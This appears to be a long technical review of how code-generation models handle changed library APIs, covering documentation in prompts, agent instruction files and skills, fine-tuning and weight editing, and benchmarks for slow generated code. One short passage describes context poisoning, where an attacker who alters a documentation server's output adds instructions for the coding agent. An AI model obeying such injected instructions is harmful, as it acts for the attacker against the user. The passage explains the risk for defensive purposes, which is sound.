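A model given current documentation can still write an older call, because both the documentation and the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training) affect the probability of each token. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a context-memory conflict. In one case, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for `numpy.unique_values`, added in NumPy 2.0, but still called the older `numpy.unique`.

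The conflict may be strongest when a function keeps its name and only its parameters change, because the familiar name makes the old arguments more likely. This fits the low rates for modified APIs in the table. In 43% of the cases where the model failed to adopt a modified API, it used the right function but did not apply the change to its parameters.

However, the study can't show how many failures the conflict caused. A new API has no earlier version for a model to have learned, yet 36% of the programs that used new APIs crashed, compared with 42% for modified APIs. Unfamiliarity alone could explain many of these failures.

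Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, tested which parts of the documentation matter. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, another small and older model, 1,670 tasks that it had failed three times without help:

| Information supplied | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the API works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
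| All of the above | 71.4% |

For new APIs, adding the name and parameters to the examples barely changed the pass rate (68.5% against 69.1%). For APIs with changed parameters, it raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4%, probably because an example doesn't always show what has changed.

These figures come from tests in which the model received the right documentation. When a search program chose five passages instead, the pass rate with all types of information fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even on 960 tasks where the search found the right API, the model did 6.4 points worse than when it received only that API's documentation. Liu, Peng and colleagues suggest that the search returned incomplete information or that the other passages distracted the model. Incomplete retrieval probably also limited how much documentation helped on GitChameleon 2.0.

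### Two companies test their own products

Vercel and Google have reported much higher success rates. Both were testing remedies for their own products, so they had an interest in a good result.

Vercel maintains Next.js, a framework for building websites. In January 2026, Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reported tests on features of Next.js 16 that were missing from the models' training data. The post does not name the model or give the number of tasks.

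| Set-up | Code built | Passed style and error checks | Passed tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with instructions to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Documentation index in `AGENTS.md` | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By default, the agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases. Instructions in `AGENTS.md` raised its use to over 95%, but the results depended on their wording. When told only that it must use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and overlooked parts of the project. In one task, it wrote the web page correctly but missed a required change to the configuration file. It made both changes when told to explore the project first.

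The index listed documentation files for the installed version of Next.js and came with an instruction to rely on them over training data. In this test, a permanent list and a clear instruction worked better than an optional skill. The agent still had to open the right file, so the test doesn't show that a model needs the whole manual in every prompt.

Vercel has since built this approach into the framework. From version 16.2, released in March 2026, new projects include an `AGENTS.md` file that gives agents access to the matching documentation, which is in the installed package under `node_modules/next/dist/docs/` (Next.js, 2026). In version 16.3 and later, the command that runs a site during development also adds the instructions to existing projects when it detects a coding agent, according to the Next.js guide. The instructions are to read the relevant guide before writing code, because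 the framework may differ from the model's training data. Vercel then retired its Next.js knowledge skills and removed the documentation tools from its MCP server, but kept skills for jobs with many steps, such as moving a site to a new caching system.

*Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes Google's test of a skill for its Gemini API, a short file with the current models and libraries, sample code and links to the documentation. On 117 prompts that asked for Python or TypeScript code, the skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 28.2% to 96.6%. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash also improved greatly, from 6.8%, while the older 2.5 models gained much less. The test counted an answer as a failure if it used one of Google's old libraries, so a program that didn't work could still count as a success.

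### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between Google's 96.6% and the 66.36% in the study by Ashik and colleagues comes from what each measured. Google checked whether the program used a current library, which is closer to adoption than to running without an error. With documentation, adoption in their study averaged 92.87% across the older models and reached 98.6% for GPT-4o mini. Google's tasks were also easier in one respect, because for all 117 prompts the model mainly needed to learn the name of the current library.

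Vercel's agent had to produce a working program, but it could explore the project and, like other coding agents, run commands and fix errors. The older models in the academic study could do none of this. Almost half of their crashes were unrelated to the updated API, and an agent could have found many of those mistakes by running the program.

The number of tasks matters too. All of Vercel's percentages fit a set of 19 tasks. If that was the number, the index beat the skill with instructions by 19 tasks to 15. Suppose the two set-ups were equally good, so that each task on which they differed was equally likely to favour either. All four would then favour the same one with a probability of

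2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125,

so the gap could easily be chance. The index's lead of nine tasks over no documentation is harder to dismiss, since the same calculation gives about 0.004.

Newer results show how much the model matters. Next.js publishes results for a set of tasks that seems to have grown to 28. The table shows a selection as of November 2026:

| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
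|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (last run in April) | 18% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (last run in April) | 43% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |

The older models' scores are probably too low, because any task added after a model's last run counts as a failure. Eight older agents scored exactly 75% with documentation, which suggests they passed every task available at the time.

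Claude Opus 5.5 and four other agents passed every task without documentation. Their training data may have included code for Next.js 16, so the result doesn't show how they would handle an API released after their cutoff.

An agent also passes a Next.js task if any of four attempts succeeds, which can hide unreliable results. *AI Agent Evaluations* from Nuxt, another web framework, lists first-attempt results separately. In that evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra has a success rate of 97%, but 84% on the first try.

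### Does the agent know that it needs to look?

An agent that looks something up can still fail to notice that a call is outdated. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) analysed 412,802 commands that agents, including some based on GPT-5.6 Luna, used to explore or run code. When agents searched a library, 64% to 87% of their search terms looked like names from code, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. The paper concludes that agents mostly check the API they remember. Such a search can confirm that an old function exists without revealing that a better one has replaced it.

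With firmer instructions, the agent read documentation or examples before writing code in 87% to 100% of attempts, up from 13%.

Real projects show a similar pattern. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 recorded coding-agent sessions. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of the agents' interactions with documentation, and API references for 1.3%. The true share for API references may be higher, because the recordings didn't capture websites read in a browser or documentation inside source code.

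Whether an agent opens a skill depends heavily on the model. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.5 used the available skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro used them in none, although both ran in the same agent software. By contrast, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents usually opened the relevant skills. Its tasks required specialist procedures, so the need for help may have been more obvious than in an ordinary web-development task.

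### Independent tests of files, skills and servers

Independent tests have found little benefit from instruction files in general. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 438 programming tasks. On the 138 tasks from projects that already had such files, the developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Model-generated files slightly lowered the success rate and increased costs by 20% to 23%.

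Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three set-ups on tasks from three Python projects:

| Agent | No project guide | Guide always in prompt | Guide opened on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The study had at most 17 tasks, so it would have detected even a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. Khatri also examined attempts that had narrowly failed and found mistakes in design or implementation rather than missing facts. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but its code waited for a request to fail and then tried again.

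These results are compatible with Vercel's. The files in both studies mostly described a project's layout, commands and conventions, much of which an agent can work out from the code, whereas Vercel's index led to information about APIs that the model had never learned. One file in Khatri's study did change Claude's behaviour by supplying a fact that was hard to guess. It included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, and Claude then ran the suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt, down from 3.7.

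Skills have done better in independent tests. Li, Liu and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks and found that skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain in software engineering was smaller, from 37.6% to 49.2%. Most of the benefit may come from procedures rather than facts about APIs. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites research by Jiang and colleagues in which skills acted mainly as a procedure in 65.7% of cases and as added knowledge in 4.5%.

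There is less evidence on documentation servers. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a case in which generated code lacked the prefix `bedrock/` when the agent worked without Context7, one such server. Nia, which makes a competing documentation tool, reports that Claude Code passed 80% of Vercel's public Next.js tests with the tool and 58% without it. Nia was testing its own product, and the "38% higher" pass rate in its headline is a relative gain, equivalent to 22 percentage points.

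### The costs of more documentation

Documentation takes up space that the model also needs for the task and its own reasoning. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) warns that with many MCP servers, tool descriptions and results can fill the available space before the agent finishes. Vercel reduced its index from about 40 KB to 8 KB and still had a 100% pass rate.

Extra text can also hurt performance on tasks that the model could already do. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) tested 31 public skills on 1,000 web-development tasks. Most of the losses were on the easy early tasks of each project, and the skills that helped one model most were often not the best for another.

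The documentation may also describe the wrong version. The manual inside the Next.js package changes whenever the project upgrades Next.js, but a separately installed skill may not. Schmid and McDonald acknowledge that users must update Google's skill themselves and that old copies could eventually do "more harm than good".

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) measured the effect of an outdated test command in an instruction file. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet first checked its bug fix with a command that ran no tests. This never happened in 40 runs with the corrected file. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but they needed extra steps.

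Web search can return current information that is too general for the task. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent that needed a program's source code but found a user help page, and did not recognise that the page lacked the necessary detail.

Text from outside the project is also a security risk. A documentation server's answer goes into the same prompt as the user's request, so an attacker who can alter the documentation can add instructions for the agent. *Context7 MCP Server*, by Grove on Chatforest, reports a critical vulnerability of this kind, called context poisoning, in Context7. Documentation inside a package avoids the outside server, but the project must still trust the package's publisher.

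## Can old APIs be corrected in a model's weights or output?

Old APIs can be only partly corrected in a model's weights or output. A program can find and replace deprecated names in the output, which removes most deprecated calls but often leaves wrong arguments. Further training can teach a model a new API, but it may damage other abilities, and repeated edits to the weights have left some models unable to write working code. Nearly all the evidence on changing weights comes from small open models released in 2024 or earlier.

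After a good correction, the model uses the new API in programs it hasn't seen, still writes the old one for projects that pin an older version, and keeps the rest of its knowledge.

### Replacing the name in the output

Wang and colleagues tested two repairs, ReplaceAPI and InsertPrompt. Both rely on a list of deprecated APIs and their replacements, and both act only after the model has written a deprecated call. ReplaceAPI works like this:

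1. The model writes `solution, qr = torch.lstsq(B, A)`.
2. A program finds `torch.lstsq` on the list and deletes the name and everything after it.
3. The program adds the new name, which leaves `solution, qr = torch.linalg.lstsq`.
4. The model continues from there and writes new arguments.

InsertPrompt instead adds a code comment that names the deprecated API and its replacement, and the model writes the whole line again.

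The researchers tried both methods on prompts from current code where the model had used the deprecated API. "Fixed" means the new line called the replacement, and "exact" means it matched the original programmer's line, ignoring the names given to the results.

| Model | ReplaceAPI, fixed | ReplaceAPI, exact | InsertPrompt, fixed | InsertPrompt, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 92.1% | 30.8% | 25.7% | 8.9% |
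| CodeGen 2B | 88.2% | 38.8% | 66.1% | 23.3% |
| CodeGen 6B | 85.2% | 43.5% | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 99.6% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 24.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 90.9% | 42.2% | 85.3% | 29.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99.5% | 48.1% | 95.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | not tested | 97.2% | 20.5% |

A line can be correct without matching the original, so the share of working repairs probably lies between the two figures.

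ReplaceAPI can't change anything before the function's name, so the repaired line in the `lstsq` example still has variables for two results instead of four, and the program crashes whatever arguments the model writes. It also can't help when a function's behaviour changes but its name doesn't, as with NumPy's new default for `rcond`, because there is no old name to find.

The model can also add to the new name after it is inserted. When ReplaceAPI inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, CodeGen 2B continued with `_meta_graph_def`, which produced a call to the wrong function. Constrained decoding could prevent this. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains, a program checks the possible next tokens at each step and sets the probability of any forbidden one to zero. A rule requiring an opening bracket after the new name would have stopped this error, but it would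 not stop the model from writing a wrong argument.

Lin et al. and Liu et al. object that generating code twice takes extra time and tokens. In tests by Lin et al., ReplaceAPI took 3.31 seconds per prompt with Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, compared with 1.56 seconds for a model with edited weights. But every prompt in that test needed a repair, while only 1,401 of the 65,596 prompts (2.1%) in the larger set they were drawn from did, so the average delay across that set would be about 0.021 × 1.75 ≈ 0.04 seconds. Even when no repair is needed, the tool must check a completion before showing it, so the user can't watch the code appear token by token.

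ReplaceAPI does not change the weights, so it does not affect the model's other knowledge. It could also follow version pins if each entry on its list recorded the version that introduced the replacement. It would then leave `torch.lstsq` unchanged in a project pinned to PyTorch 1.8, which lacks the replacement.

### Fine-tuning on new APIs

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A common low-cost method, LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

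W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, training adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

In *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to teach models one API change at a time. GPT-4 generated 161 fictional changes to 54 Python functions, such as a `reverse` option for `numpy.argsort`, so the models couldn't have learned them already. It also wrote 670 tasks that needed the changes. A solution counted only if it passed every test with the changed function and failed at least one with the old function, which excluded programs that avoided the new feature.

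The table shows the success rate with one attempt. The last two columns give the score on 82 general programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, before and after fine-tuning on examples.

| Model | No help | Documentation in prompt | Fine-tuned on documentation | Fine-tuned on examples | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% | 39.8% | 17.0% |
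| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% | 49.3% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% | 67.1% | 37.3% |

Training on the documentation taught the models almost nothing they could use. Training on examples worked much better, but two of the three models lost around half of their general ability.

Fine-tuning on examples also worked better than putting documentation in the prompt, but the comparison is uneven. The fine-tuned models were trained on two worked solutions for the same change, while the prompt contained only a description of the function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 58.7% of the tasks with the description alone, twice the rate of the best fine-tuned model.

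In *CODESYNC* (ICML 2025), Wang, Chu and colleagues tested real changes to the parameters of 220 APIs in six Python libraries. They trained five models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on ten examples per API. They tried both ordinary fine-tuning and preference training, which uses pairs of old and new calls to make the new call more likely relative to the old one.

In the main test, models wrote a call's arguments, and their answers were compared with the expected text using BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlapping word sequences. The best method for each model raised its score from 6–8 to 24–32. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19 without training. These scores don't show how many calls would run.

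The trained models kept more of their general ability than those in CodeUpdateArena. With five attempts per problem, they scored 84% to 106% of their original HumanEval results. But HumanEval can miss damage. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B kept at least 92% of its HumanEval score, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about APIs fell from 31% to below 8% with every method. Random guessing would give 25%. The researchers found that the model had become worse at following instructions and no longer answered in the required form.

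### Editing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing is meant to change one piece of a model's knowledge without changing the rest. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT treat part of the model as a lookup table, in which "the US president is" acts as a key and a name as the value. They calculate a change to the weights that attaches a new value to the key. An API call has no such key, because many different lines of code can come before it. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) calls these methods "fundamentally inapplicable" to code.

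Lin and colleagues tested ten editing methods on prompts that had led three small models to write deprecated APIs. After each edit, they tested the model on the same prompt, a reworded version, a different program that needed the same API, and unrelated code. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. The first three columns show how often the model wrote the new API, and the last shows how often it still made its original call in unrelated code.

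| Method | Same prompt | Reworded prompt | Different program | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| MEMIT | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and stores each correction with the model's internal state at that point. It applies the correction only when a similar state occurs, so it corrected the API call for the exact prompt but rarely for others. AdaLoRA, a form of LoRA that trains the most important layers more heavily, also corrected the call in other programs, but it changed about half of the unrelated calls.

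Lin and colleagues designed AdaLoRA-L to limit that damage. For each API, it calculates how important each layer i is:

Sᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (∂L/∂wᵢⱼ)²

Here L is the model's error in predicting the new API's name, and the n values wᵢⱼ are the layer's editable weights. A high score means that small changes to the layer strongly affect the prediction. Layers that score highly for every API probably hold general knowledge, so AdaLoRA-L does not edit them and instead edits layers that matter mainly for the target API. With AdaLoRA-L, HumanEval scores changed by less than one percentage point, whereas AdaLoRA lowered Qwen's from 46.9% to 36.6%.

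The results give little evidence that the edited models learned how to use the new APIs, although the researchers recommend AdaLoRA-L over ReplaceAPI when the arguments matter. On the original prompts, AdaLoRA-L reproduced the programmer's whole line in 63.9% of cases, against 22.8% for ReplaceAPI, but those lines had been used for the edit. In different programs, AdaLoRA-L reproduced 21.4% and ReplaceAPI 22.8%, and ReplaceAPI was also slightly ahead on the other two models.

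### What happens after many edits

In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) ran the programs that edited models wrote instead of comparing their text. They invented 140 API changes and tested seven editing methods on CodeLlama 7B, CodeQwen1.5 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, with five attempts per problem.

Many programs passed without using the new API. After a single edit with GRACE, CodeLlama solved 41% of the problems where it had previously relied on the old API, but it used the new one in only 13% and found a way around it in the other 28%. On problems that allowed no workaround, no method got above 20%. (All those scores are multiples of 10%, which suggests a set of only about ten problems.)

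When edits accumulated, four of the seven methods, including ROME and MEMIT, left all three models unable to solve any problems, even those whose APIs had not changed. One edited model wrote only "defdefdef". GRACE did best: models edited with it solved 52% to 58% of the problems with changed APIs and 81% to 95% of the others. They may have stayed stable partly because GRACE's corrections rarely apply to new code. The test did not include AdaLoRA-L, so its good results for single edits may not hold after hundreds of edits.

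### Training a model to follow updates

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For API updates, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, chose a reward other than the obvious one of whether the code runs under the new version. They argued that the aim was to migrate the code rather than to solve a problem from scratch. A reward based only on tests could also encourage workarounds like those Chhetri and colleagues found.

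They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 2,000 real updates. Each prompt contained old code and a description of the change, and the model had to write the new version. If s is the similarity between its answer and the expected code, from 0 to 1, the reward was:

- −2 if the answer was not valid Python syntax
- 3.5s − 1.5 otherwise

A valid answer with a similarity of 0.8 earned 1.3 points. The model gained another point if it used the required answer format and lost a point if it didn't.

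The researchers then tested the models on CodeUpdateArena's invented changes, with the documentation in the prompt. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score from 67.3% to 78.7%, slightly above the 75.7% of the 32-billion-parameter version without this training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to only 69.4%. DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 gained less from reinforcement learning, rising from 59.1% to 63.6%. These pass rates include workarounds, so they aren't comparable with the lower rates in the earlier CodeUpdateArena table. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score fell from 84.1% to 81.7% after reinforcement learning and to 70.2% after fine-tuning.

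The test updates were not in the training data, so the models had learned how to follow a description of an update rather than learning particular updates. A new library release would therefore need a new description but no new training.

### Projects that pin an old version

None of these experiments on weights tested whether a model could still write the old call for a project that needs it. Some methods deliberately make the old call less likely. For example, CURE, introduced in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026), trains a model to avoid deprecated APIs and use their replacements. According to the paper, suppressing the old API alone often leads to mismatched or incomplete code. But a model that can no longer write `torch.lstsq` is worse for anyone on PyTorch 1.8, where the replacement doesn't exist.

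Wu and colleagues tried to adapt one model to many versions. Their benchmark, VersiBCB, covers 36 Python libraries in 601 combinations of versions. They built it by moving working programs to older and newer versions until something broke, then having an agent repair the code. A solution has to pass its tests with the stated versions installed. The researchers compared three ways of adapting Llama 3.1 8B:

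- **Retrieval** adds documentation and examples for the stated versions to the prompt.
- **Version experts** are sets of LoRA weights, each trained for a group of library versions. A router chooses which to use for each task.
- **Cached memory** loads stored internal states that the model computed earlier from information about an environment.

The table shows how many tasks the model solved in one attempt. For the "unseen" tasks, the researchers randomly changed the versions of up to five libraries.

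| Adaptation | New code (335 tasks) | Migrating code (334) | New code, unseen versions (184) | Migrating code, unseen versions (215) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 142 | 27 | 78 |
| Retrieval | 51 | 147 | 30 | 87 |
| Version experts | 50 | 145 | 25 | 73 |
| Cached memory | 51 | 161 | 30 | 98 |

For new code, the gains of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance. Cached memory helped more with migration, although it sometimes supplied the wrong pattern, such as a Fourier transform for real numbers when the task needed one for complex numbers.

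The version experts did worse than the unadapted model on unseen versions, partly because the router picked poorly matched experts. In one task for version 1.12.0 of the `datasets` library, it picked an expert trained on version 1.1.3. The experts did help the model avoid deprecated calls. Of 82 migration tasks that forbade such calls, the model solved 41 with the experts and 35 without. The study did not measure the model's unrelated abilities, but the original weights stay frozen, so switching the experts off restores the original model.

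### The cost of keeping up

AdaLoRA-L took an average of 3.8 seconds per edit on one consumer graphics card, plus one to three minutes per model to choose which layers to edit. Wang, Chu and colleagues counted about 6,000 changed APIs in six libraries over roughly two years. At that speed, editing them all would take a little over six hours.

Finding examples and checking for damage are harder. Only 220 of those 6,000 changed APIs had at least 15 usable calls in public code. Someone must also test the model for damage after each round of edits and repeat the work for every new model. Users of commercial models usually can't edit the weights.

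Documentation adds tokens to every request, but it can add few when the right passage is known. The descriptions in CodeUpdateArena averaged 129 tokens. A tool can also choose the text that matches a project's version pin, replace it after an upgrade and use it with any model. Ashik and colleagues showed that older models often misused an API even when given its documentation, and ReCode's training reduced this weakness. For a library that changes often, training a model once to follow documentation is therefore more practical than editing its weights after every release.

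## How is a slowdown in generated code measured?

Researchers measure a slowdown by timing the generated code against the previous version or a reference solution. The comparison is useful only if the inputs are demanding enough to expose a difference and the timings are consistent enough to trust. Several popular benchmarks fail to meet one or both conditions.

### How easy inputs hide slow code

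One HumanEval problem asks for the prime factors of a number. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Performance analysis of AI-generated code*, print the solutions of several models. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's solution works like this, with the variable names changed:

```python
def factorize(n):
    factors, d = [], 2
    while d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            factors.append(d)
            n //= d
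        else:
            d += 1
    return factors
```

The loop tries divisors all the way up to `n`. The human-written reference solution stops at about the square root of `n` and adds whatever is left to the list, because a number with no factor up to its square root must be prime. The table shows how many times each loop runs:

| Input | DeepSeek-Coder | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,003 (a prime) | 1,000,002 | 1,000 |
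| 1,048,576 (2 to the power 20) | 20 | 21 |

The model's loop runs a thousand times as often for the prime, but one fewer time for the slightly larger number, 2 to the power 20, because every division by 2 halves `n`. A speed test that used only that number would therefore show no slowdown. CodeLlama 7B and Copilot Chat also wrote loops that run about a million times for the prime.

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks designed to measure speed: EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Together they contain 1,538 tasks, each with a baseline solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own inputs, and the second was measurably faster in only 94 tasks (6.1%).

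In one Enamel task, the program must check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The baseline tries every triple, while the faster solution goes through pairs and looks up the third number needed. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, so the baseline checks at most 20 triples and the faster solution at most 14 pairs. With 1,000 numbers and no match, they would check about 166 million triples and 500,000 pairs.

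The problem lay partly in small inputs and partly in the "faster" solutions themselves. The researchers inspected 308 of the tasks without a measurable difference. In 99 of them, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those it was identical to the baseline. The other 209 contained changes that should have saved time, such as a better algorithm, but the inputs did not expose the difference.

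Le and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o each write a more demanding set of inputs. These changed the results for code from three other models. The table shows how often each model's code was measurably faster than the baseline:

| Model | Original inputs | DeepSeek's inputs | GPT-4o's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.2% | 25.7% | 26.1% |
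| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 17.8% | 17.0% |

The original inputs made the three models look much more alike than they were.

### Generating demanding inputs

Simply choosing large inputs isn't enough. Half of all large whole numbers are even, for example, so a program that tests for primes can reject them after one division. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, built EvalPerf with a method that adapts the inputs to each task:

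1. A language model reads a correct solution, considers what would make it slow, and writes a program that generates inputs of an adjustable size. For a test of primes, the generator counts down from the chosen size to the nearest prime.
2. The researchers run the generator with a size of 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, until a correct solution exceeds 20 seconds or 16 GB of memory.
3. They keep a task only if its solutions require more than a trivial amount of computation and fall into at least four groups with clearly different speeds.

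The model writes a generator because the inputs, such as a list of a million numbers, could be too long for it to write out. Of 342 tasks with enough correct solutions, 121 met the criteria, but only 25 would have with the hardest inputs from an existing set of functional tests. *TRACE* (2025), a benchmark for code translated between programming languages, also measures the time and memory each generated input requires and uses the results to guide the next round.

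Even so, Le and colleagues found a measurable difference in only 16 of EvalPerf's 118 current tasks (13.6%), which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for four speed groups. The two studies may have used different inputs, since the EvalPerf example that Le and colleagues discuss uses only small lists.

### Noise and instruction counts

The same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. Other programs compete for the processor, and its caches, which hold recently used data, may have different contents. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, took several precautions when they timed bug fixes written by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max:

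- They ran each test a few times before timing it, because the first runs also load code and fill caches.
- They repeated the test until the fastest fix took 4 to 8 seconds in total. The median number of repetitions was 16,000.
- They did all this five times, starting a new process each time.
- They reserved processor cores for each measurement, so that no other program could use them.

A short warm-up may not be enough for languages such as Java, which compile parts of a program while it runs. *Run a benchmark*, part of the manual for the Python timing tool pyperf, warns that some benchmarks never settle at a stable speed. A 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, described a Java benchmark with a 20-second warm-up and 15 seconds of measurement. Its results varied by 11.8% and produced many false alarms, and the speaker's first advice was to run it for longer.

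Another way to reduce noise is to count the instructions that the processor executes. Liu and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same program differ by at most a few hundred instructions, while most of their tests execute far more, sometimes billions. Their efficiency scores were also nearly the same on four computers, with GPT-4 Turbo's ranging from 89.9 to 90.7 out of 100. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) uses instruction counts to train models, because random variation in timings would otherwise affect the reward.

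Instruction counts also revealed more differences between the bug fixes than elapsed time did. Peng and colleagues compared several correct fixes for each of 262 problems. The fixes differed by a statistically significant amount in instruction count for 42% of the problems and in elapsed time for 35%. If all the fixes had been equally fast, the 5% threshold would have produced about 13 false positives by each measure, far fewer than the 110 and 91 differences they found.

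An instruction count leaves out time spent waiting, which is part of the elapsed (wall-clock) time that users experience. A program that accesses scattered memory locations can take longer than another that executes the same number of instructions, because the processor waits for data. Waiting for a disk or a network has the same effect. A study that reports only instruction counts can therefore miss a slowdown that users would notice.

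### When the set-up reverses the result

Repeating a measurement reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every run in the same way. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed in *Producing wrong data without doing anything obviously wrong!* that a harmless-looking detail of an experiment can lead to the wrong conclusion. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two such details in *Merged, Not Measured*: the order in which a build tool joins a program's compiled files, and the amount of text in the system's environment variables. Both affect where code and data sit in memory, and therefore how well the processor's caches work, so either can turn an apparent speed-up into a slowdown.

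If a new version of the code is 1% faster, but its position in memory happens to slow it by 3% on the test machine, it will look about 2% slower. More runs with the same set-up will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Mytkowicz and colleagues found that none of 133 recent research papers had dealt adequately with this bias. One of their remedies is to vary the set-up at random, so that its effects tend to cancel out.

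### Four statistics and what they measure

Most studies use a statistical test to decide whether a difference in speed could be due to chance. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the programs were equally fast. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

The Mann-Whitney test compares two sets of runs without assuming that the times follow a bell curve. Suppose five runs of each version take these times, in milliseconds:

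- Old version: 100, 102, 104, 106, 108
- New version: 103, 105, 107, 109, 111

The test compares every new run with every old one. The new run is slower in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives a p-value of 0.22, so the slowdown could easily be chance. If the new run were slower in all 25 pairs, the p-value would be about 0.008. With only three runs of each version, the two-sided test can't produce a significant result, because the p-value is 0.10 even when every new run is slower than every old one.

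Cliff's delta uses the same pairs to describe how far the two sets overlap:

δ = (pairs where the new run is slower − pairs where it is faster) / all pairs

In the example, this is (19 − 6)/25 = 0.52. Values above 0.474 are conventionally called "large", although the test here couldn't rule out chance.

The label "large" is misleading because delta doesn't measure how much slower the program is. If ten old runs take between 100.0 and 100.4 milliseconds and ten new runs take between 101.0 and 101.4, the new version is only 1% slower, but delta has its maximum value of 1 because every new run is slower than every old one. Delta would also be 1 if each new run took an hour. In the tests by Le and colleagues, 92 of the 94 significant differences were "large", yet the average saving in these cases was as low as 6.6% on one benchmark.

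Li and colleagues counted generated code as slower only if the Mann-Whitney test was significant and delta was above 0.33. They ran each program ten times, so the two-sided test is significant only if one program is slower in at least 77 of the 100 pairs of runs, which already gives a delta of at least 0.54. The delta condition therefore excludes nothing, and the counts can include very small slowdowns because neither condition measures how much slower the code is.

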